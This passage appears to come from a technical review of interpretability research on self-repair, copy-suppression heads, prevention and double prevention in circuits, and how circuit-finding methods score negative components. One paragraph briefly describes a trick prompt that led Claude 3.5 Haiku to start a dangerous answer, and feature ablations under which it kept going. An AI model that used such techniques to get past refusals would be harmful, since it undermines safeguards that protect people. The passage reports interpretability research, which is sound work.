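Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible by ablating head 10.11 of Pythia-160M on ordinary text and examining the tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most. The neuron that compensated most on a given token usually had a negative effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards, even though the layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token. In Llama-7B, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

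The most responsive of thousands of neurons will always show a large response, so these figures don't show that a few neurons produce the whole effect. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of neurons in the final layer make small changes that largely cancel out. The top neurons also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

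LayerNorm can also cause this kind of repair. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also found that self-repair across ordinary text was incomplete, and that it varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation.

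### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue for a single explanation, in which later components already respond to the ablated component's signal in the intact model and ablation only changes the strength of that signal. They found the same roughly linear responses in four larger models judging whether statements were true, where 68 of the 81 neurons and other weight directions tested had a reliable slope.

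This fits the negative heads well, since they suppress "Mary" before any ablation. It is less informative about backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative γ a "counterweight", but a head whose contribution rises from +0.07 to +0.21 would also have a negative γ without ever suppressing "Mary". The linear fits are evidence against a sudden switch within the tested range, but they don't show that every responding head was a suppressor. They also don't explain the variation that Rushing and Nanda found across ordinary text.

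In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the resulting repair into weaker copy suppression, changes in all other heads and MLPs, and changes in the final rescaling.

In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads normally lowered the logit difference by 0.41. Ablating the top ten retrieval heads reduced that suppression by 0.32, a third of the total repair of 0.97. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of the repair. The copy-suppression heads' share is close to the 39% in GPT-2 Small, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the GPT-2 XL total includes MLPs and rescaling.

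Suppression heads that weaken can restore only as much as they were originally suppressing, unless their effect changes sign. In GPT-2 XL, when 20 or more retrieval heads were ablated, the other components contributed at least twice as much repair as the suppression heads.

The amount of suppression available also differs greatly between small and large Pythia models. Gupta and colleagues compared them by estimating what happens when ablation removes 0.5 of direct contribution to the logit difference.

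| Measure | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal copy suppression | 1.1 (25% of the logit difference) | 0.2 (5%) |
| Loss remaining after suppression weakens | 27% | Nearly 90% |
| Final change in logit difference | About +0.05 | About −0.38 |

In the 410M model, the combined responses slightly overcorrect for the ablation, while most of the damage remains in the 12B model. Other attention heads also compensate less in the larger models. The tests used to identify suppressors were developed for head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, which could explain some of the difference. If larger models suppress copying in ways these tests are less able to detect, some of their suppression would be counted as part of the other components' response.

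Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models have less excess copying to correct. Using the logit lens, they found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the lead of "Mary" over "John" peaks before the final layer and then falls, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it is largest at the output. Across training checkpoints of four Pythia models, copy suppression broadly rose and fell with the size of this early peak. That fits the theory that suppression develops to correct crude copying, but the researchers didn't change the amount of copying to see whether suppression changed too.

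## When is suppression prevention, and when is it double prevention?

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. It also leaves head 11.10 less to suppress, which by itself makes "love" more likely. Philosophers who study causation call the first kind of effect prevention and the second double prevention, and researchers can test for each by removing components.

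### Three everyday cases

The simplest test for a cause is counterfactual. In *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Collins gives the example of Suzy throwing a rock at a bottle. Her throw seems to count as a cause if the bottle wouldn't have shattered without it. Ablating a model component applies the same test to it.

Prevention means stopping something that would otherwise have happened. In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall discusses a case in which Smith sets out to stab Jones and Brown prevents the stabbing by frightening Smith off.

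Double prevention means stopping something that would have prevented an outcome. In Hall's example, Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. An enemy fighter would have shot Suzy down, but Billy shoots it down first, and Suzy bombs her target.

In preemptive prevention, one preventer acts before another can. Suppose Ann catches a brick flying towards a window. Ben, standing behind her, would have caught it if she had missed. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) lists such cases separately from double prevention.

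The table shows what happens in each case when one or both of two participants are absent.

| Who is absent | Does Smith stab Jones? | Does Suzy bomb the target? | Does the window break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | Yes | No |
| Brown / Billy / Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Smith / enemy fighter / Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Both | No | Yes | Yes |

Reversing every "yes" and "no" in the answers for prevention gives the answers for double prevention, so the same set of removals can count as either, depending on the outcome we ask about. Double prevention also needs something else to produce the outcome, such as Suzy's bomber, without which there would be no bombing, whatever the two fighters did.

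The same point holds if Smith shoots Jones dead a year after Brown prevents the stabbing. If Brown hadn't acted, Jones would already have died of stab wounds, and Smith couldn't have shot him dead. Brown therefore prevented the stabbing but was a double preventer for the shooting.

It sounds wrong to say that Brown caused the shooting, and philosophers disagree about whether double prevention is causation at all. Hall distinguishes two kinds of causation, dependence and production. An outcome depends on an event if the outcome wouldn't have happened without the event. An event produces an outcome if it helps to bring the outcome about through a connected series of steps. De Vreese and Weber present the bomber case as involving only dependence. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, distinguishes "interrupting" from "blocking" double prevention and argues that only interrupting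 is causation.

Hall's distinction between dependence and production roughly matches two standard methods for studying models. Ablation tests for dependence, while direct logit attribution is closer to a test for production because it measures what a component itself adds to a logit. Ablating a double preventer can therefore have a large effect even when its direct logit attribution is very small.

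### "Love", "war" and "Mary"

Suppose again that "love" and "war" are the only possible next words and that head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love" from 5 to 3. Suppose also that earlier copying heads supplied 3 of the original 5, and that 10.7 writes nothing when those heads are absent.

| Removed | Logit of "love" | Logit of "war" | Probability of "war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 73% |
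| Head 10.7 | 5 | 4 | 27% |
| Copying heads | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 88% |

Head 10.7 is a preventer if the outcome is that "love" wins, because the four rows are then no, yes, no, no. It is a double preventer if the outcome is that "war" wins, because the rows are then yes, no, yes, yes. McDougall and colleagues don't use the term "double prevention", so applying it here is an inference from their results.

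On the Mary-and-John sentences, head 10.7 fails the test for prevention. McDougall and colleagues note that the negative heads reduce the lead of "Mary" over other tokens, but not enough to change the model's top prediction, which is usually "Mary". The heads would count as preventers only for a more specific outcome, such as "Mary" getting a probability above 60%.

When the two heads lower "Google" in favour of "Apple", they also seldom determine which word the model ranks higher. Judging by the earlier ablations, they were double preventers for the fact on about 3% of prompts.

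### Heads that act on other heads

Inside the model, the S-inhibition heads prevent the name movers from copying "John". This copying is a real possibility, because it happened when Wang and colleagues inverted the S-inhibition signals.

For the outcome that "Mary" wins, the S-inhibition heads are only partly double preventers, because attention that doesn't go to "John" has to go elsewhere, often to "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name.

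Suppose a name mover puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", and adds 5 to a name's logit per unit of attention. "Mary" gets 3.0 and "John" gets 0.5, a lead of 2.5. Without the S-inhibition heads, the name mover might put 0.35 on each name and add 1.75 to both, leaving no lead. Half of the lost lead comes from copying "John" more, which the S-inhibition heads had been preventing, and half comes from copying "Mary" less. The S-inhibition heads therefore redirect the name movers as well as restraining them, as if Billy had persuaded the enemy pilot to help bomb the target. This division is an inference from how attention works, and Wang and colleagues don't make it.

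Heads 10.7 and 11.10 resemble Ann and Ben. In the earlier toy chain, a copier adds 3 to a logit, suppressor A subtracts 1.20, and suppressor B subtracts 0.54 but would subtract 0.90 without A. A's direct effect on the logit is −1.20, which makes it a preventer. A also has an indirect effect of +0.36 because it reduces how much B subtracts, which makes it a double preventer for the same token.

Whether A's prevention is also preemptive depends on how strong the rival token is. The last three columns show whether the suppressed token would win against three different rivals.

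| Removed | Logit | Rival at 2.5 | Rival at 2.0 | Rival at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.26 | No | No | No |
| A | 2.10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1.80 | No | No | Yes |
| A and B | 3.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the rival at 2.5, either suppressor is enough, so A preempts B just as Ann preempts Ben. With the rival at 2.0, B alone can't suppress the token enough, so A is an ordinary preventer. With the rival at 1.5, it takes both suppressors.

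McDougall and colleagues describe head 11.10 as backing up 10.7. This is close to preemptive prevention, though the philosophical label is again an inference. Their measurements on web text don't show how often 11.10 alone would have been enough.

Lewis's *Causation as Influence* distinguishes early from late cutting by whether the preempted process stops well before the end or only at its last step. Head 10.7 cuts early, because it acts before head 11.10 has calculated its attention. Early cutting is easier to detect because the outcome depends on an intermediate step, which depends on the preempting cause. Here the intermediate step is 11.10's query, which path patching can measure.

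McDougall and colleagues write that the name movers "prevent" backup heads from attending to "Mary". But if the outcome is that "Mary" scores higher than the other name, the name movers produce that outcome while holding back other heads that could produce it. This is preemption, and the outcome itself is not prevented. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many philosophers take preemption to show that an event can be a cause even when the outcome doesn't depend on it. The name movers fit this description well, because they normally supply most of the right name's lead, yet removing all three hardly reduced it.

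These relations may differ between models. In one Stanford GPT-2 model, McDougall and colleagues found a head that suppressed the right name less after they ablated the name movers. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, this head normally attended equally to the right name and to the second mention of the wrong one.

### Known names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest reported double prevention in a large model concerns whether the model answers a question at all. Researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using the method from *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a substitute that imitates them using units that are easier to interpret, called features, and then drew a graph of which features raise or lower others on a particular prompt.

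When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and gives no answer, because the name is invented. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this response. Features that respond to the chat format activate the group, so it seems to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

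The researchers describe this as the inhibition of a default. Calling it double prevention is a small inference, since the known-answer features stop other features from blocking an answer. The interventions mostly support this reading.

| Question about | Normal response | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | No answer | Known-answer features up | Names a seemingly random sport |
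| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Known-answer features down | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Unknown-name features up | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No answer | Known-answer features up | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Known-answer features strongly down | Refuses |

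The random sport is good evidence of double prevention, because the known-answer features allowed an answer without supplying the right one. Billy likewise allows a bombing without dropping a bomb. "Basketball" has separate sources in the model, including features about Michael Jordan and a more general route from the word "sport".

The evidence has gaps. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activations, and they think they have found only part of the mechanism. The interventions they describe also change only one group of features at a time. A full test would require turning down the known-answer and "can't answer" features together on the Jordan question. If the known-answer features matter only because they inhibit the "can't answer" group, the model should answer "Basketball" again.

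The Karpathy case shows how the circuit can fail. The model named a well-known deep-learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers suggest that the familiar name was enough to inhibit the "can't answer" features, so double prevention removed the block on answering even though the model didn't know the answer.

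Replications are scarce. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports similar experiments on the base version of a small Google model. They tested whether features that respond to a known name can cause the model to answer. Because the base model has no default refusal for known names to inhibit, the experiments couldn't test double prevention.

The post's experiment added 4,697 features to the Batkin prompt, all of which were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. Adding them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. At five times, the probability fell to 1.6% and the output no longer made sense. The result looks more like production than release, because the added features probably include some that represent basketball, whereas the known-answer features in Haiku led to an arbitrary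 sport.

Removing features in Gemma also gave no sign of a compact switch. Ablating all 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" on the Jordan prompt by 30 percentage points, but ablating the same number of random features had about the same effect. Another 106 features were active for three famous people and for none of the invented ones. Removing them lowered the prediction by only 1.8%, less than removing 535 random features did. According to the post, its tools may be the reason, because they break each layer into features separately, while Anthropic's features can span several layers.

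Earlier work on the same model gives better support. Researchers found directions in the base model that distinguish known from unknown names. Steering the chat version along these directions could make it refuse questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. The researchers suggest that chat training reused a distinction the base model already had. In Haiku, too, the default seems specific to the chat setting, since without the chat format the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

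*Abstention Geometry Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is separate from its tendency to decline to answer. The link between recognising something and releasing an answer may therefore be weak or absent in some models.

Haiku also has features in its late layers that resemble head 10.7. One is active when "Austin" is the likely next word and lowers that word's logit. Another lowers the logit of "rabbit" but raises those of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Anthropic's researchers suspect that such features regulate confidence but are unsure of their role. The model still preferred "Austin" and "rabbit" in these examples, so the features reduced each word's lead over the alternatives without preventing the outcome.

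### Can a sum have a default state?

Smith was on his way to stab Jones when Brown frightened him off, so it is clear what would have happened otherwise. A logit, however, is a sum of positive and negative numbers with no meaningful zero, and nothing in the sum makes the positive numbers the default and the negative ones an interference. Calling a negative contribution "prevention" might therefore mean only that it is negative.

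That is a fair criticism of calling a head a preventer when it always writes the same thing. But a preventer's effect depends on the threat. If Smith had stayed at home, Brown would have had nobody to frighten. We can check for this dependence by combining the logits from the four runs:

interaction = (nothing removed) − (A removed) − (B removed) + (both removed)

Let A be head 10.7 and B the copying heads. In the "love" and "war" example, the interaction for the logit of "love" is 3 − 5 − 2 + 2 = −2. If the head instead subtracted 2 from "love" regardless of what the copying heads did, removing only the copying heads would leave a logit of 0, and the interaction would be 3 − 5 − 0 + 2 = 0. The head would still lower the logit that the copying heads raise, but its effect would not depend on them.

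Real copy suppression has this dependence, at least on the Mary-and-John sentences, where head 10.7 largely stops favouring "Mary" without the name movers' signal. The calculation should use logits, because softmax creates interactions between probabilities even when the components simply add. The rescaling before the logits are computed can also create small interactions, so a value close to zero isn't evidence of prevention.

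Haiku has a measurable default in the chat setting, where its "can't answer" features are active until something inhibits them.

### Does the choice of ablation decide the answer?

The value that replaces a removed component's output can change whether the component appears to suppress or promote a token. Suppose a suppressor adds −3 to a token's logit on one prompt, −4 on a second prompt and −1 on average. On the first prompt, zero ablation raises the logit by 3 and mean ablation raises it by 2. Replacing the output with the one from the second prompt lowers the logit by 1, which makes the suppressor look like a promoter.

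Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads might then have kept sending part of their signal, and the ablation would have underestimated how much they prevent.

Every counterfactual depends on what replaces the thing removed, since "without Brown" could mean that the street was empty or that a different passer-by was there. For prevention, a sensible replacement is what the component writes when there is no threat. For head 10.7, that would be its output on a similar text where earlier layers don't predict any word from the context. If the sign of the effect changes under other reasonable replacements, the label should include the replacement used.

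Whether suppression counts as prevention or double prevention also depends on how much the rest of the model is allowed to change in response to an intervention. Anthropic's researchers used a trick prompt that made Haiku begin a dangerous answer, then start the next sentence with "However" and refuse. They turned off features that respond to the start of a new sentence. When they froze the attention weights, the model mostly refused directly, without "However". When they let attention change, it continued the dangerous answer. The features therefore seem to affect only the wording of the refusal when attention is frozen, but the refusal itself depends on them when attention can change.

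Both results can be right, because freezing attention excludes one of the routes by which the features act. Hitchcock argues that an account of causation should capture the many ways events can be connected instead of looking for a single causal relation. For a model, that means labeling each path separately, and head 10.7 needs two labels even for its effect on a single logit.

### Is every suppression a double prevention?

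Softmax makes all tokens compete, so lowering one raises the probability of every other. If a token has probability p and its logit falls by d, the probability of each other token is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − p · (1 − e^(−d)))

When "love" has a probability of 73%, lowering its logit by 2 makes every other token about 2.7 times as likely. This includes "war" and thousands of tokens that had almost no chance of coming next. If any rise in probability counts as double prevention, head 10.7 is a double preventer for almost the entire vocabulary, and by the same reasoning a head that promotes "love" prevents every other token.

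Most of these cases drop out if the test is which token ranks first. A token that goes from 0.001% to 0.0027% does not rank first either way, so only "war" passes. But "war" passes because it was the runner-up, and the head would have done the same for any other runner-up. Calling the head a double preventer for "war" is correct by this test but adds little to saying that the head lowers "love".

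The term "double prevention" is more informative when one component changes what another does. For example, the known-answer features in Haiku inhibit the "can't answer" features, and head 10.7 gives head 11.10 less to suppress. Researchers can test both effects by holding one component fixed while changing the other. Head 10.7 has no comparable effect on whatever promotes "war", because their outputs interact only in the softmax.

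## Have circuit analyses credited negative components or overlooked them?

Some circuit analyses have credited negative components, and others have overlooked them. Wang and colleagues included heads 10.7 and 11.10 in their circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, even though they lower the logit of the right name. Some later automatic methods missed these heads, and a circuit without them scores better by one common measure. Whether an analysis includes negative components depends largely on whether it looks for every component that affects the answer or only for those that help the model give it.

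### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it and measured the average logit difference that remained. A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F(C) is this average for the circuit and F(M) is the average for the full model. F(M) was 3.56, and the gap for the 26-head circuit was 0.46.

Faithfulness can't show that a circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of the routes performs exactly like the model but leaves out half the mechanism. The team therefore added a test of completeness. It takes a set of heads K from the circuit, removes K from both the circuit and the model, and checks whether the two still match:

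incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the two-route example, K can be the entire known route. Removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still produces the answer through the other route, so the gap is large.

A circuit is complete only if the gap is small for every possible K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. So the team tested ten random sets, each class of heads in turn, and ten sets from a greedy search that built up K step by step to make the gap as large as possible.

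A further test, minimality, checks whether each head in the circuit matters. For each head, the team looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K, rather than K alone, changed the circuit's logit difference. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. The test measures only the size of the change, so a head that lowers the logit difference can also pass.

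### A smaller circuit with a better score

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a reduced one without negative or backup name movers. It kept the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. The reduced circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the fuller circuit.

The likely reason is that the effects of the reduced circuit's omissions cancel out. The fuller circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10, and the reduced one has between 3.46 and 3.66, so leaving heads out raised it by roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Dropping heads 10.7 and 11.10 should have raised it, but most of the omitted heads help with the task or do little, so dropping those should not have. Both circuits also lack whatever the rest of the model contributes, and in the reduced circuit the missing suppression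 seems to make up for that loss. This explanation is an inference from the direction of the heads' effects, since the team didn't break the difference down by head.

Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the reduced circuit was incomplete. When the team removed the same heads from the model and the reduced circuit, the model kept a much higher logit difference. For example, removing the name movers hardly affects the model because backup heads replace them, but the reduced circuit has no backup heads. The fuller circuit stayed close to the model in these tests.

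It is less clear how much of the mismatch came from the missing negative heads. The backup and negative heads both contribute to the model's self-repair, and the reduced circuit lacks both, so the test can't separate their effects. Adding only the backup heads to the reduced circuit and repeating the knockouts would show what the negative heads contribute.

Both circuits did much worse under the greedy search. It found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the fuller circuit and the model, and similarly large gaps for the reduced circuit. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the team did not explain them. Including the negative heads therefore didn't make the circuit complete.

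### How omissions can cancel

Suppose a model has a copier that adds 3 to the logit difference, a helper that adds 1.5 and a suppressor that subtracts 1.5. The model's logit difference is then 3.

| Circuit | Score | Share of the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 3 | 100% |
| Copier and helper | 4.5 | 150% |
| Copier and suppressor | 1.5 | 50% |
| All three | 3 | 100% |

A circuit containing only the copier is perfectly faithful, even though it omits two components that each change the score by half its total. Adding one of them without the other makes the circuit less faithful.

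Knockouts inside the circuit don't reveal omitted components if those components never react. The copier circuit has only two possible sets K, the empty set and the copier itself. With nothing removed, the circuit and the model both score 3. With the copier removed, the circuit scores 0, and so does the model, because the helper and the suppressor still cancel, so the circuit passes every completeness test.

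Now suppose the suppressor always subtracts a third of what the other two components write. It still subtracts 1.5 in the intact model. Without the copier, it subtracts only 0.5 from the helper's 1.5, so the model scores 1 and the circuit scores 0. The knockout now shows that the circuit is missing something. Copy-suppression heads do respond to what other components write, so such tests might detect them, but they would miss a suppressor that always writes the same thing.

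Averages can hide the omission too. Suppose the helper and the suppressor cancel over two prompts but not on either one:

| Prompt | Copier | Helper | Suppressor | Model | Copier circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +3 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| B | +3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | +3 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit's average matches the model's exactly, but the circuit is wrong by 2 on each prompt. Averaging the size of the error on each prompt, instead of comparing the two averages, would reveal this.

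Even if the cancellation holds on every prompt, comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary may still reveal it. Suppose the copier raises "Mary" by 3, the helper lowers "John" by 1.5, the suppressor lowers "Mary" by 1.5, and the only other word, "the", has a logit of 0. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3 in both the full model and the copier circuit. But the model gives "Mary" 79% and "the" 18%, while the circuit gives them 91% and 5%. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.12.

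When two omitted components cancel on every token and every prompt, researchers cannot find them by comparing outputs. They would have to remove components that lie outside the circuit. In the toy model, removing only the helper lowers the score to 1.5, and removing only the suppressor raises it to 4.5.

### Why ACDC missed the negative heads

Wang and colleagues found the negative heads by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search by pruning edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component or the logits.

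ACDC starts at the logits and works backwards through the model. At each edge, it replaces the normal signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names, and measures how much the chosen score worsens. If the score worsens by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit.

ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold when it used the logit difference as its score, because it discards any edge whose removal raises the score, however large the effect. In the toy model, cutting the copier's edge lowers the score by 3 and cutting the helper's lowers it by 1.5, so a threshold of 1 keeps both. Cutting the suppressor's edge raises the score, so ACDC discards that edge.

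KL divergence avoids this problem because it penalizes any change to the output caused by removing an edge. Even so, the main circuit that ACDC found with KL divergence contained neither the negative name movers nor the previous-token heads. Both appeared only at a lower threshold, 0.00398, which left 443 of 32,923 edges. That circuit included edges between heads 10.7 and 11.10, but also many heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The published circuit may have wrongly omitted some of these heads, though the ACDC paper describes them as extraneous.

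The original ACDC results don't support the claim in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for tasks including this one.

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, found the negative name movers with a method that never measures a head's effect on the answer. They compared ordinary sentences for the task with altered ones in which a third person does the giving, so no name occurs twice. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's heads for just ten examples, then reduced each output to a code number for its strongest feature. A head belongs to the circuit if enough of its codes occur only on the ordinary sentences:

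score = codes found only on ordinary sentences / all codes found

If a head produces codes 4 and 9 on ordinary sentences and codes 9 and 12 on altered ones, its score is 1/3. A softmax across heads and a cut-off then determine which heads to include. A suppressor and a copier can score equally well because the score depends only on whether the head's output changes with the task.

The same feature limits the method, because a head could change its output without affecting the prediction, and the score doesn't show whether a head promotes or suppresses a name. O'Neill and Bui also used the published circuit as the correct answer, so their accuracy figures depend on how good that circuit is. The method finds candidates quickly, but they still need to be tested with an ablation or a projection onto the vocabulary.

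### Ranking edges by size or by sign

Testing every edge takes a long time in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes:

edge score = (corrupted signal − normal signal) · gradient of the loss

Here the loss is the negative of the task score, so a helpful edge gets a positive score and a suppressing edge gets a negative one. The estimate can fail when the loss is flat around the normal signal but changes further away. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) developed EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points (five in the paper) between the corrupted and the normal input.

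Averaging also makes KL divergence usable with gradients. The divergence from the model's normal output is zero at the normal input, and so is its gradient, so plain EAP would give every edge a score of zero. The gradient isn't zero at the in-between points included in the average.

Whether a circuit analysis keeps negative components depends on how it selects components after scoring them. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, so an edge scored −1.5 ranks as high as one scored +1.5. They note that selecting the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs better on the task, but would discard components that matter because they lower performance. They contrast their method with that of Prakash and colleagues (2024), who prioritised components with a positive effect.

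Absolute ranking doesn't guarantee that a circuit will include the suppressors. On a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges. Neither circuit based on directly measured effects did as well. Hanna and colleagues were wary of this success because the circuit might have performed well by omitting important heads that work against the right answer.

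They also didn't establish that their circuits are complete. Testing completeness with random knockouts takes a lot of compute, and it isn't obvious which knockouts to choose. Overlap with a published circuit is another measure, but it is only as reliable as that circuit.

### Two scores for two questions

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, separates the two aims. It starts from a normalised version of faithfulness:

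f = (circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (full model's score − fully ablated model's score)

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and a value above 1 means it outperforms the model. The benchmark measures f for circuits of increasing size and computes two scores from the results. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best.

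The table shows the difference in the toy model when the components are added in two orders. Each area is approximated by the average over the three circuit sizes.

| Order of adding components | f with one | f with two | f with three | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, helper, suppressor | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| Copier, suppressor, helper | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

A method gets a higher CPR by leaving the suppressor until last. CMD is the same for both orders, because it penalizes overshooting the model by half and undershooting it by half equally.

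*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests using CPR to find what makes a model perform well and CMD to explain the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, still reports CMD for Llama 3.1.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will add them to its circuits early, which lowers f and makes CMD worse. This happens in the toy model with the circuit of copier and suppressor. But adding the helper early makes CMD worse by the same amount, so CMD penalises any circuit that contains only one side of a cancellation, as small circuits often will, whether or not that side is negative.

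Circuits in real models can score far above the full model. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report a CPR of about 2.5 for GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task and above 5 for Google's Gemma-2 2B. The Gemma circuits therefore had more than five times the full model's normalised score, averaged over circuit sizes. Missing suppressors could explain much of this, but the circuits also leave out everything else that might lower the score.

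### Balancing helpful and harmful edges

Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking edges by absolute score can put too many negative edges in a circuit. To address this, they use a positive-negative ratio, which reserves part of the circuit for helpful edges. For a 10-edge circuit with a ratio of 0.6, the method first takes the six edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the other four places by absolute score, regardless of sign.

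They also checked whether the signs were stable by recalculating the scores on ten resamples of the training prompts. The score changed sign between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, and for 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions. They used this result to build a filter, called bootstrapping, that keeps an edge only if its average score is reliably positive or reliably negative.

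The table gives CMD on the validation prompts for the standard method and for each change by itself. Lower is better.

| Model and task | Standard | With ratio | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, names | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
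| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

The ratio nearly halved the error for GPT-2 Small but helped in only three of the six cases. The researchers chose the ratio separately for each model and task, using the value that worked best on these same prompts. The ratio is therefore a setting that makes circuits match better, and it doesn't measure how much suppression a model contains.

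The filter improved CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four. An edge's sign can flip because the estimate is noisy or because the edge helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Discarding edges of the second kind would remove real suppression that varies with the prompt. CMD may also have worsened because the filter left too few edges to rebuild the larger circuits. Scoring the unstable edges separately on different types of prompt would help distinguish noise from suppression.

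### What AND, OR and ADDER gates leave out

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces incomplete circuits to the way components combine their inputs. In an AND gate, a component has its effect only if all its inputs are present; in an OR gate, any one input is enough; and in an ADDER gate, the inputs add up.

Most methods corrupt one signal in a normal run ("noising"). The alternative is to restore one normal signal in a corrupted run ("denoising"). They reveal different gates:

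| Gate | Corrupt one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output changes | No change |
| OR | No change | Output changes |
| ADDER | Output changes | Output changes |

Two interchangeable name-copying heads would form an OR gate. Corrupting one has no effect while the other still works, so a method that only corrupts signals can miss them. A greedy method such as ACDC usually discards the head it tests first and keeps the other, which is essential once the first is gone.

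Chen and colleagues combined the two kinds of intervention and tested the result on three tasks in GPT-2 Small. They classed edges that mattered only under noising as AND edges, those that mattered only under denoising as OR edges, and those that mattered under both as ADDER edges. Removing two edges from an ADDER gate changed the output much more than removing one, while removing one edge from an AND gate changed it about as much as removing two. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, but removing them from the model did more damage, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that they are more complete.

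None of the three gates describes an input that lowers the output. An ADDER gate could include one in principle, but Chen and colleagues describe its inputs as contributions whose removal weakens the effect. They conclude that the smallest faithful circuit must contain every ADDER edge. The copier, helper and suppressor are a counterexample, because the copier alone is faithful. Their conclusion also requires assuming that contributions don't cancel.

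Their measure of completeness has a similar problem. It removes the circuit from the model and treats a larger loss of performance as a sign of a more complete circuit. Removing the copier, helper and suppressor leaves a score of 0, but removing only the copier and helper leaves −1.5. A circuit that omits the suppressor would therefore look more complete than the whole mechanism.

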